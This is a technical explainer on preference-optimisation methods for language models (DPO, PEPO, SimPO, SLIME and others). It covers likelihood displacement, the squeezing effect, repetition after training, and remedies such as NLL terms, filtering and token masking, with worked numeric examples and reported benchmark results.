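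The guarantee assumes that the answers in the dataset came from the reference model. The new function alone does not resolve the three-answer example, because $y_3$ is still absent from the loss, and the loss can still be low for any split of probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. But if the pairs did come from the reference model, an answer with a probability of one third would soon appear among them. In practice, the assumption often fails. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, whose answers come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on these answers cannot access the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned.

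### PEPO

Barla and colleagues offer a method that does not require those probabilities. PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and trusts an answer only as far as the most sceptical of them does. It works as follows:

1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ equal parts with no overlap.
2. Train one policy on each part. The policies share the starting model, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights (a low-rank adapter). The loss is DPO's with a positive amount λ added to the scaled gap, $-\log\sigma(\beta h + \lambda)$. SimPO subtracts its margin γ and so demands a wider gap, while PEPO's λ makes do with a narrower one.
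3. For each answer, take the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies gives it, after a correction that puts their implicit rewards on a common scale. Divide by the sum over all answers.

The sum in the last step, like DPO's $Z$, is impossible to compute. PEPO avoids it by drawing a complete answer from one of the policies, then accepting or rejecting it. The acceptance probability is the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to the answer, divided by the probability assigned by the policy that produced it. If PEPO rejects the answer, it draws another. A faster, approximate variant applies this rule token by token.

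Suppose two policies have trained on different pairs for the three-answer prompt. One gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, and the other gives 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Without the correction, PEPO takes the lower probability for each answer, which gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.09. Dividing by their sum, 0.70, gives final probabilities of 0.86, 0.01 and 0.13. The first policy had drifted towards the unseen answer, $y_3$, and taking the lower value removes most of that drift. PEPO accepts a share of draws equal to the sum, here 70%, so sampling takes longer on prompts where the policies disagree.

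Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends only on single-policy coverage and requires no knowledge of where the data came from. The proof assumes a finite number of prompts and answers, each with its own freely adjustable probability. Language models don't meet these conditions, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't cover its actual use. They also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on Yi-34B. The number of policies mattered more than λ.

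PEPO's protection comes from disagreement between its policies, which may be a weak point. The policies all start from the same model, and if they generalise from their separate data in the same wrong direction, the lowest probability will be wrong too. PEPO also takes more compute to run, because all $L$ policies must score every candidate answer.

### Stronger and weaker reference models

So far the reference model has served as a fixed point, but developers choose it, and the choice changes the DPO loss. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO's reference terms act as a separate target margin for each pair:

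$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

In the worked example of the previous section, the reference log-probabilities were −100 and −160, which gives a margin of 6 at β = 0.1. The margin the policy has to exceed is high when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a much higher probability than the rejected one. If the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability, the margin is negative, and the policy can exceed it while still ranking the pair wrongly. Mistakes in a weak reference model can therefore carry over into the trained one. Adding SimPO's fixed margin to DPO did not help. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues think the margin already built into DPO is the likely reason.

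They also suggest that a smaller β helped on Mistral-Base because staying strictly close to a weak reference model may do more harm than good. Before preference optimisation, that model had a length-controlled win rate of only 8.4% on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama-3-Instruct, which started at 26.0%, they found that a β as large as 10 could work better. This contrast fits the idea but is weak evidence for it, because the two models also differ in their training and preference data, and a β of that size is a SimPO setting, and SimPO's loss contains no reference model. A proper test would change only the reference model.

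The reference model also has to suit the data. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for an answer that the reference model gives zero probability, and unreliable where that probability is very small. An answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gets the same implicit reward as one that rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten, although the model will still practically never produce the first. They take this as a reason to drop the reference model, as SimPO and ORPO do, or to average over several. Another option is to train on answers generated by the starting model, as Meng and colleagues did in their Instruct experiments, because it can plausibly produce both answers in every pair.

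## Why preferred answers can become less likely

State B of the worked example is a case of likelihood displacement, which several research groups reported in real training runs in 2024. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the pattern and defined it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset.

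If the combined probability of the two answers in a pair falls, the probability of other answers must rise by the same amount. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they paraphrase it. They call it catastrophic if those answers are substantially worse, although the training loss is the same in both cases.

The definition compares the end of training with the start, so a fall during training is not enough to meet it. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a vision-language model in which the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose briefly and then dropped to about +2, while that of the rejected answers dropped to −25. Because a reward of +2 means that the preferred answers were still more probable than under the reference model, this run does not meet the strict definition.

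### What one training step does to each answer

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and the rejected answer's log-probability, so that a DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small and the batch contains only this pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

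Subtracting the second from the first gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between the answers widens as intended. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$.

In a model with two parameters, where $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the dot product is 2 and $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, so the preferred answer changes by 1 − 2 = −1. The rejected answer changes by 2 − 5 = −3. The ratio is the same as in state B, where the two answers lost 10 and 30. When the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way, the dot product is large, and pushing the rejected answer down lowers the preferred answer by more than the direct upward push raises it.

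### Training on a single word

Earlier papers had blamed likelihood displacement on limited model capacity, on datasets with many pairs, on answers with many tokens, or on the SFT stage before preference optimisation. Razin and colleagues removed these complications one by one. Their prompts presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and each reply was a single token, such as "Yes" or "Never". After a short SFT stage, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one preference pair, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. They counted only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

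| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", also "yes" and "Yeah" |
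| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The probabilities are averages over the runs, and each records the largest fall between any two steps, so a run may have recovered some of the loss by the end. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved among Llama-3-8B's separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and versions of each with a leading space. In the catastrophic cases, the preferred and rejected words were close in meaning. For example, models trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to output "Yes".

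Razin and colleagues found similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO in place of DPO. Displacement can occur without any of the other suspected causes, though they may still make it worse.

### The geometry of embeddings

Razin and colleagues explain why "Yes" gains probability by analysing the last stage of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, the unembedding $W_z$. The token's score is the dot product $W_z\cdot h$, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The analysis assumes that training can adjust both kinds of vector freely and that the training steps are very small.

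When both answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The score of any other token $z$ then changes by its dot product with that direction. Suppose that unembeddings have two coordinates, the first for how affirmative a word is and the second for something that all short replies share. Let "No" be (−1, 2), "Never" (−2, 2) and "Yes" (1, 2). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), which simply means "more affirmative". Moving $h$ by two units in that direction has these effects:

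| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never (rejected) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown by 2, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. These numbers are invented, but the example is consistent with an experiment in which the larger part of $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$ was orthogonal to $W_{y_w}$ for every model and word pair. Tokens can therefore gain probability from the step without resembling the preferred token.

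The example leaves out the other half of the step, which adjusts the unembeddings and pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stayed fixed and only the unembeddings changed, training on one such pair could never make the preferred token less likely. Ren and Sutherland also kept $h$ fixed when they proposed the squeezing effect, in which lowering a rejected token's probability shifts probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. The squeezing effect therefore can't fully explain displacement.

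When the dataset has more than one pair, the pairs also affect each other. A preferred token loses probability if another prompt's pair rejects it. It can also lose probability when the other pair involves two quite different tokens. Hidden embeddings of different prompts tend to point in similar directions, so training on the second pair also makes its preferred token more likely on the first prompt.

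### The CHES score

For answers with many tokens, the hidden embeddings themselves begin to matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_w^{<k}}, \qquad H_l = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|} h_{x,\,y_l^{<k}}$$

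where $h_{x,\,y^{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. The formula has the same shape as the condition for a fall, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score means more similar answers and predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

The CHES score simplifies the exact expression, in which each product of two hidden embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. CHES sets all these coefficients to 1. In the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, so the score has to be judged mainly by whether it works in practice.

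To test the score, they calculated it for pairs from UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm. They then took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, each step up in score brought more displacement for every model. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. Two simpler similarity measures, the edit distance between the answers and the dot product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

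The score depends partly on answer length. Nearly all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms. Pairs with high scores therefore often have a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. To filter data, Razin and colleagues used a second version of the score that corrects for this by dividing $H_w$ and $H_l$ by the lengths of their answers.

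### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues also tried a more realistic task than one-word replies, training a model to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two answers to each from the model before training it. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both answers had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

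After DPO, refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The only goal of the training was refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the prompts before training, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. In those pairs, DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it did with "No" and "Never". These pairs had high CHES scores, as did pairs of two non-refusals. Training only on refusal pairs or only on non-refusal pairs also reduced the refusal rate. A different set of answers to the same benchmark came from many models and had human labels. DPO on that set did not cause displacement or reduce refusals.

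This is good evidence that displacement can undo the purpose of training, but the set-up makes displacement more likely. Developers who sample pairs from a model that already behaves well will get many near-ties, which they can discard. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the failure is universal, and they note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement there is usually benign. For ordinary answers, their theory can't yet predict which texts will become more likely.

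### Mathematical answers that differ in one token

Displacement is benign only when the probability moves to other good answers. A mathematical problem has few correct answers, so nearly any displacement does harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found lower scores in mathematics and reasoning after DPO.

*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analyses pairs whose answers differ in a single token. For example, the preferred answer might be "6 × 4 = 24, so she pays 24 dollars" and the rejected answer "6 × 4 = 26, so she pays 24 dollars". The tokens before the mistake have the same context in both answers, so their gradients cancel. At the mistake, DPO raises the probability of "24" and lowers that of "26", as intended.

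The second "24" comes after the mistake and appears in both answers, so DPO pushes its score up after the correct product and down after the wrong one. For a token with probability $p$, the push on its own score is proportional to $1 - p$. If the model gives the second "24" a probability of 0.9 after the correct product and 0.5 after the wrong one, the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.5. Because the two contexts are almost the same text, the model represents them in almost the same way, and the pushes largely combine into a net effect of about −0.4 on a token that belongs to the correct answer. A long solution has many such tokens after the first mistake, and the drops in their probability can outweigh the gain at the mistake itself.

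This mechanism depends on the two answers being nearly identical word for word. In general chat data, two answers can share few words and still have similar hidden embeddings, and Razin and colleagues found that edit distance there did not predict whether preferred answers would become less likely.

### Likelihood displacement in SimPO

Razin and colleagues ran their experiments with DPO and IPO. They cover SimPO only in an appendix, as one of several losses that give the two log-probabilities different weights. SimPO divides each by its answer's length, so its step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w/|y_w| - g_l/|y_l|$. The preferred answer then becomes less likely if

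$$\frac{|y_w|}{|y_l|}\; g_w\cdot g_l \;>\; \|g_w\|^2$$

For two answers of equal length, this is the same condition as for DPO. It is harder to meet when the preferred answer is shorter than the rejected one, and easier to meet when it is longer. With the gradients from the two-parameter example, the probability of a preferred answer half as long as the rejected one would not change. If the preferred answer were twice as long, the left side would be 4 and the right side 1, and it would lose probability faster relative to its upward push than under DPO. Length normalisation therefore changes which pairs cause displacement but does not eliminate it.

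The target margin γ does not appear in the condition, but a larger γ makes each pair influence training for longer, including pairs that lower the probability of their own preferred answer. Meng and colleagues found, consistent with this, that the average log-probability of preferred answers on held-out data fell as they raised γ. They suspected a trade-off between separating the rewards and keeping likelihoods sound. Answer quality still rose at first, so some displacement was compatible with better answers.

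### An NLL term, DPO-Positive and filtering

The simplest remedy is to add an NLL term with weight λ, like the one in CPO, to the DPO loss. This term pushes the preferred answer up by $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ at every step. In the two-parameter example with β = 0.1, DPO pushes the preferred answer down by 0.05 at the start of training, so any λ above 0.05 reverses the fall. The NLL term continues to act after the model has learned to rank the pair and DPO's gradient has faded.

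Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive or DPOP, applies a penalty only when the preferred answer has dropped below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta h - \beta\lambda\max\big(0,\; \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h$ is again the gap in log-ratios. In state A the preferred answer has gained probability, so the penalty is zero and the DPOP loss is 0.127. In state B its log-probability has fallen by 10. With λ = 5, the penalty lowers the term inside the logistic function by 5, from 2 to −3, and the loss becomes 3.05. The DPO loss is 0.127 in both states.

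A third approach changes the reference penalty that DPO is derived from. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties that apply a function $f$ to the ratio of policy to reference probability. It proves that $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more to prevent displacement, but does not prove that this condition is sufficient. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and scored about as well as DPO, though most of the tests used one model and one dataset.

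Filtering removes the pairs with high CHES scores without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, both an NLL term and filtering prevented the fall in refusal rates, and filtering raised them further. However, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates fell again once they kept more than about 15%. They did not train on a random 5% of the pairs for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from using less data. The UltraFeedback test, with 512 pairs in every group, shows that the score matters for likelihood even when the amount of data is equal.

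The same remedies look much worse on chat benchmarks. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used each remedy to train an SFT version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| DPO with NLL term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
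| DPOP | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs that CHES filtering kept | 6.16 | 11.93 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs that CHES filtering kept | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

Every established remedy in the table scored below plain DPO, and adding the NLL term erased most of DPO's gain over the SFT model. Displacement on chat data may be largely harmless, in which case keeping the preferred answers from becoming less likely mainly restricts useful change. But Pang and colleagues were promoting their own method, MixDPO, and they don't report the weight of the NLL term. Too large a weight would make training little more than SFT on UltraFeedback answers, and in a separate test that kind of training scored even lower than the SFT model.

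MixDPO applies DPO to pairs whose ratings clearly differ, then ordinary SFT to the preferred answers of the 7,387 pairs with nearly equal ratings. Its high scores suggest that supervised training need not harm chat quality if it replaces DPO's comparison of answers on these harder pairs. The evidence is mixed, however, because MixDPO scored below DPO on Arena-Hard with the same Llama model.

Pang and colleagues' results give limited support to the usual defence of the NLL term, which is that it protects mathematical performance even though it lowers chat scores somewhat. CPO, which has an NLL term, scored 54.5% on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B and 35.5% with Mistral-7B, against 52.5% and 30.5% for DPO, while its AlpacaEval 2 scores were lower with both models. But CPO also lacks a reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the NLL term. The GSM8K scores are also all multiples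 of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a margin of error of about seven points. KTO, which has no NLL term, scored highest on GSM8K with both models.

### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combined an NLL term with protection for the rejected answer. They argue that rejected answers are often fluent and partly correct, so a model that learns to avoid every token in them may also lose good grammar and valid reasoning. Their loss needs no reference model and has three parts:

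$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w\,\bar\ell_w \;+\; \lambda_l\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log p_t - \delta)^{p}\Big] \;+\; \lambda_d\,\max(0,\, m_h - \Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta - m_s)\big)$$

Here $\bar\ell_w$ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer, $p_t$ is the probability of a token in the rejected answer, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' averages. The function softplus(z) is $\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of $\max(0, z)$.

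The first part is the NLL term. The second grows steeply when a token of the rejected answer becomes very unlikely. With the paper's settings (δ = 1.25 and an exponent of 2.5), a token with a probability of 1% is penalised about fifty times as much as one with a probability of 29%. The third part widens the gap Δ between the answers and has no effect once Δ reaches the hard margin $m_h$ of 1.5. The soft margin $m_s$ of 1.0 weakens this effect as Δ approaches $m_h$.

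Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback, first with SFT on a third of the data and then with each method on the rest. They compared the models' answers on Arena-Hard with those of the instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B.

| Model | Method | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | SFT only | 4.56 | 7.5 |
| | DPO | 4.92 | 11.1 |
| | SimPO | 4.22 | 7.6 |
| | SLIME | 5.49 | 9.7 |
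| Qwen3-4B | SFT only | 5.40 | 32.1 |
| | DPO | 5.30 | 39.0 |
| | SimPO | 5.72 | 25.8 |
| | SLIME | 5.93 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | SFT only | 4.71 | 7.6 |
| | DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| | SimPO | 5.03 | 0.7 |
| | SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard it was not clearly better than DPO with any of them, because the error ranges overlap, and it scored lower with Llama3.2-3B. Afanasyev and Iov take SimPO's weak results, especially the 0.7% with Gemma3-4B, as evidence that a loss based only on the gap makes models "unlearn" good answers. However, they infer this displacement from benchmark scores and report no probabilities for the preferred answers.

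Afanasyev and Iov also used the same learning rate and the same γ for every model in their SimPO runs. Their γ of 0.2 is below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. A small γ should cause less displacement, so displacement is a doubtful explanation for the collapse. They kept SLIME's settings fixed across models too, but they tried several exponents on Gemma3-4B, and the default scored best on the same two benchmarks.

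Afanasyev and Iov also removed parts of the loss one at a time, again with Gemma3-4B. Without the NLL term, the MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing the protection for rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74, removing the soft margin to 5.80, and removing the hard margin to 5.90. The NLL term appears to account for most of the advantage over DPO. Pang and colleagues found the opposite when they added an NLL term to DPO. The two experiments differ in model size, benchmark, loss and probably the weight of the term, so it remains unclear whether the term inherently lowers chat quality or does so only with certain tuning. Afanasyev and Iov tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, on English benchmarks, and did not measure mathematics or refusals separately.

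## Repetition and incoherent text

After preference training, a model may repeat a sentence over and over, stop mid-answer, or write incoherent sentences. A model loops when it finishes a phrase and then gives a high probability to each token that would repeat it. Loops are therefore more likely when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. Preference training can cause this concentration as a side effect of lowering the probability of rejected answers.

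### The squeezing effect

In a DPO run, the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer often fall together. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked where the lost probability goes. They analysed a single prediction in which training changes only the last layer of the model. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$ and the softmax probability $p_i$, one step that pushes down the rejected token $l$ changes the scores as follows:

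$$z_i' = z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq l), \qquad z_l' = z_l - \eta\,(1 - p_l)$$

Here η is the step size. Every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gains the most.

Suppose the model can begin a sentence with one of four tokens. The preferred answer begins with "This" and the rejected answer with "Perhaps", but the model gives the highest probability to "It". The table shows the probabilities after different steps with η = 2.

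| Step | It | This | She | Perhaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Push down "Perhaps" | 0.878 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Push down "Perhaps" and push up "This" | 0.310 | 0.654 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Push down "It" | 0.482 | 0.374 | 0.118 | 0.026 |

Pushing down "Perhaps" adds 1.4 to the score of "It", 0.4 to that of "This" and 0.16 to that of "She". The probability of "It" rises by 0.178. About nine tenths of that comes from "This" and "She", because "Perhaps" had a probability of only 0.02. A second step of the same kind raises "It" to 0.973 and lowers "This" to 0.021. This concentration of probability on the most likely token is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that such a step always lowers the probability of the rejected token and raises that of the most likely other token. If that other token already holds most of the probability,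 all the rest fall. The effect also tends to be stronger when the rejected token is already improbable.

Such changes compound over a phrase. A ten-token phrase made up of the most likely token at every position has a probability of 3% if each token's probability is 0.70, 27% if it is 0.878 and 76% if it is 0.973.

The third row of the table adds DPO's upward push on the preferred token. When both pushes apply to the same context, their effects on "It" and "She" cancel, and "This" gains as intended. Squeezing therefore happens only when the two answers have different contexts, as they normally do once their wording diverges. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

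In the last row, the rejected token is the one the model gives the highest probability, and lowering that probability raises the probability of every other token. On-policy data is closer to this case, because answers sampled from the model tend to be ones to which it gives high probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain why on-policy DPO often works better than training on answers from other sources.

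Later papers reproduce the squeezing effect and propose different remedies. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds it in a plain softmax model without a language model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, attributes the effect to rejected answers that are already easy to dismiss. DPO's gradient weight should shrink for pairs with such answers, but the paper argues that it often doesn't shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss and recommends an optimiser that avoids them.

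### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the likelihood of several kinds of answer, including rephrased versions of both answers in the pair and answers to other questions. Nearly all of these answers became less likely during DPO.

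To find where the missing probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves by less, from −130 to −90. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern when it applied DPO to pairs of computer programs.

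These results are good evidence that DPO can make a model's predictions much more concentrated, but weaker evidence that it causes loops. The most likely tokens in this test don't form a text that the model wrote, because the model predicted each one from the preceding words of the preferred answer rather than from its own output. Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrated predictions could explain the repeated phrases other researchers had reported, but they didn't count repetitions. Eight passes is also a lot of training, as Meng and colleagues used only one.

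One proposed remedy is to run SFT on both answers in each pair before starting DPO. The rejected answer is then no longer improbable when DPO pushes it down, which should weaken squeezing. In a test, the most likely tokens did gain probability more slowly. Before DPO, the model trained on both answers was slightly worse than one trained only on preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%. The judges compared overall quality, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from less repetition.

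### Removing length normalisation from SimPO

Experiments with SimPO provide more direct evidence of repetition. Meng and colleagues trained models using versions of SimPO without the target margin and without length normalisation, and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | Mistral-Base (%) | Mistral-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 8.4 | 17.1 |
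| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Removing length normalisation did far more damage than removing the margin. When Meng and colleagues examined the answers, they found long and repetitive text.

Without the division by length, an answer's reward is β times the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If a preferred answer has 200 tokens and a rejected answer has 100, both with an average of −1 per token, their sums are −200 and −100, so the preferred answer starts with a much lower reward. If the rejected answer's sum doesn't change, the preferred answer gets the higher reward only when its average rises above −0.5. A typical token's probability then has to rise from 37% to more than 61%. Training on many such pairs pushes the model to assign very high probabilities to tokens in long texts. Looping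 text is a plausible result because it is both long and easy to predict.

The measurements fit this explanation. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without length normalisation and 0.34 with it. When the preferred answer was the shorter one, the version without normalisation still gave it a lower average log-probability than the rejected answer. But length alone can't explain the drop in quality, because Mistral-Instruct lost 13 points even though its answers on AlpacaEval 2 became slightly shorter on average.

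DPO doesn't divide by length either, but both answers start with an implicit reward of zero, so the longer one doesn't have to make up for a lower starting reward. DPO's correlation was 0.59, which is between the values for the two versions of SimPO.

### Learning rates that are too high

SimPO's developers warn that a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or nothing but repetition. They recommend values at least ten times lower, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The learning rate scales every step, and in the four-token example a larger step moves more probability to the favourite token at once. Large steps can also disturb the model's predictions on text unrelated to the preference pair, which might explain the incoherent sentences.

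The warning doesn't directly apply to other methods. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports using DPO with a learning rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1. But Meta's models had up to 405 billion parameters, and most of the preference data came from recent versions of the models in training. Meta also changed the loss to make training more stable.

A learning rate within the recommended range does not guarantee good results either. Afanasyev and Iov used an initial rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in the SimPO run in which Gemma3-4B collapsed on Arena-Hard. However, they trained low-rank adapters, so their rate may not be comparable with those SimPO's developers recommend.

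### Shared formatting tokens in Llama 3

Meta's changes dealt with two faults that its developers saw under DPO: some answers repeated their endings, and others stopped abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* links both to the special tokens of the chat format, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Meta hypothesises that the faults arise because these tokens occur in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO has to make them more likely and less likely at the same time.

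One conflict could produce both faults. The push on a token's own score is proportional to one minus its probability, as with the shared token "24" in the arithmetic example. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.95 after the preferred answer and 0.80 after the rejected one. The upward push is then 0.05 and the downward push 0.20. If the model represents the two endings in much the same way, the net push is −0.15, and the model becomes less likely to stop. It may then repeat its closing words after completing the answer. If the two probabilities are swapped, the net push is +0.15 and the model may stop too early.

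Meta's first fix was to mask the formatting tokens, leaving them out of the DPO loss for both answers, though the model still reads them as part of the text. The second was an NLL term on the preferred answer with a weight of 0.2, which according to Meta preserves the desired formatting and guards against likelihood displacement.

An NLL term can lower the win rate in other set-ups. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, while the GSM8K score rose by 8 points.

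The developers of the Ling models used masking for the opposite purpose. In a DPO stage described in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), they used pairs that contained the same reasoning in different formats. They masked everything except the formatting, so that training would correct the format without making sound reasoning less likely.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ordinary text in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, they found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55% of the text in the answers and 86% of the text shared by the two answers in a pair. Their method counts tokens in 4,000 training pairs and masks every distinct token that accounts for more than 0.2% of the total. These are mainly words such as "the" and "of", punctuation, line breaks and list markers.

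To check that frequent tokens carry little information about quality, researchers had an existing reward model rank pairs of answers, both complete and edited, and compared its choices with human labels. The model agreed with the labels 67.8% of the time on complete answers, 61.4% without the frequent tokens, and 51.7%, close to chance, with only the frequent tokens. Removing the same number of tokens at random gave 56.7%, so the frequent tokens mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

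With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, masking raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8% and its Arena-Hard score from 52.1% to 53.4%. These modest gains are consistent with Meta's hypothesis that shared tokens interfere with DPO, but they don't show whether masking reduces repetition, because both benchmarks score an answer's overall quality.

### Measuring repetition

Researchers can measure repetition by counting n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A text's distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number, so one minus this score is the share of n-grams that repeat earlier ones. For example, "I hope this helps" written three times has twelve words and eleven two-word sequences. Only four of those sequences are different, so the distinct-2 score is 4/11, or about 0.36.

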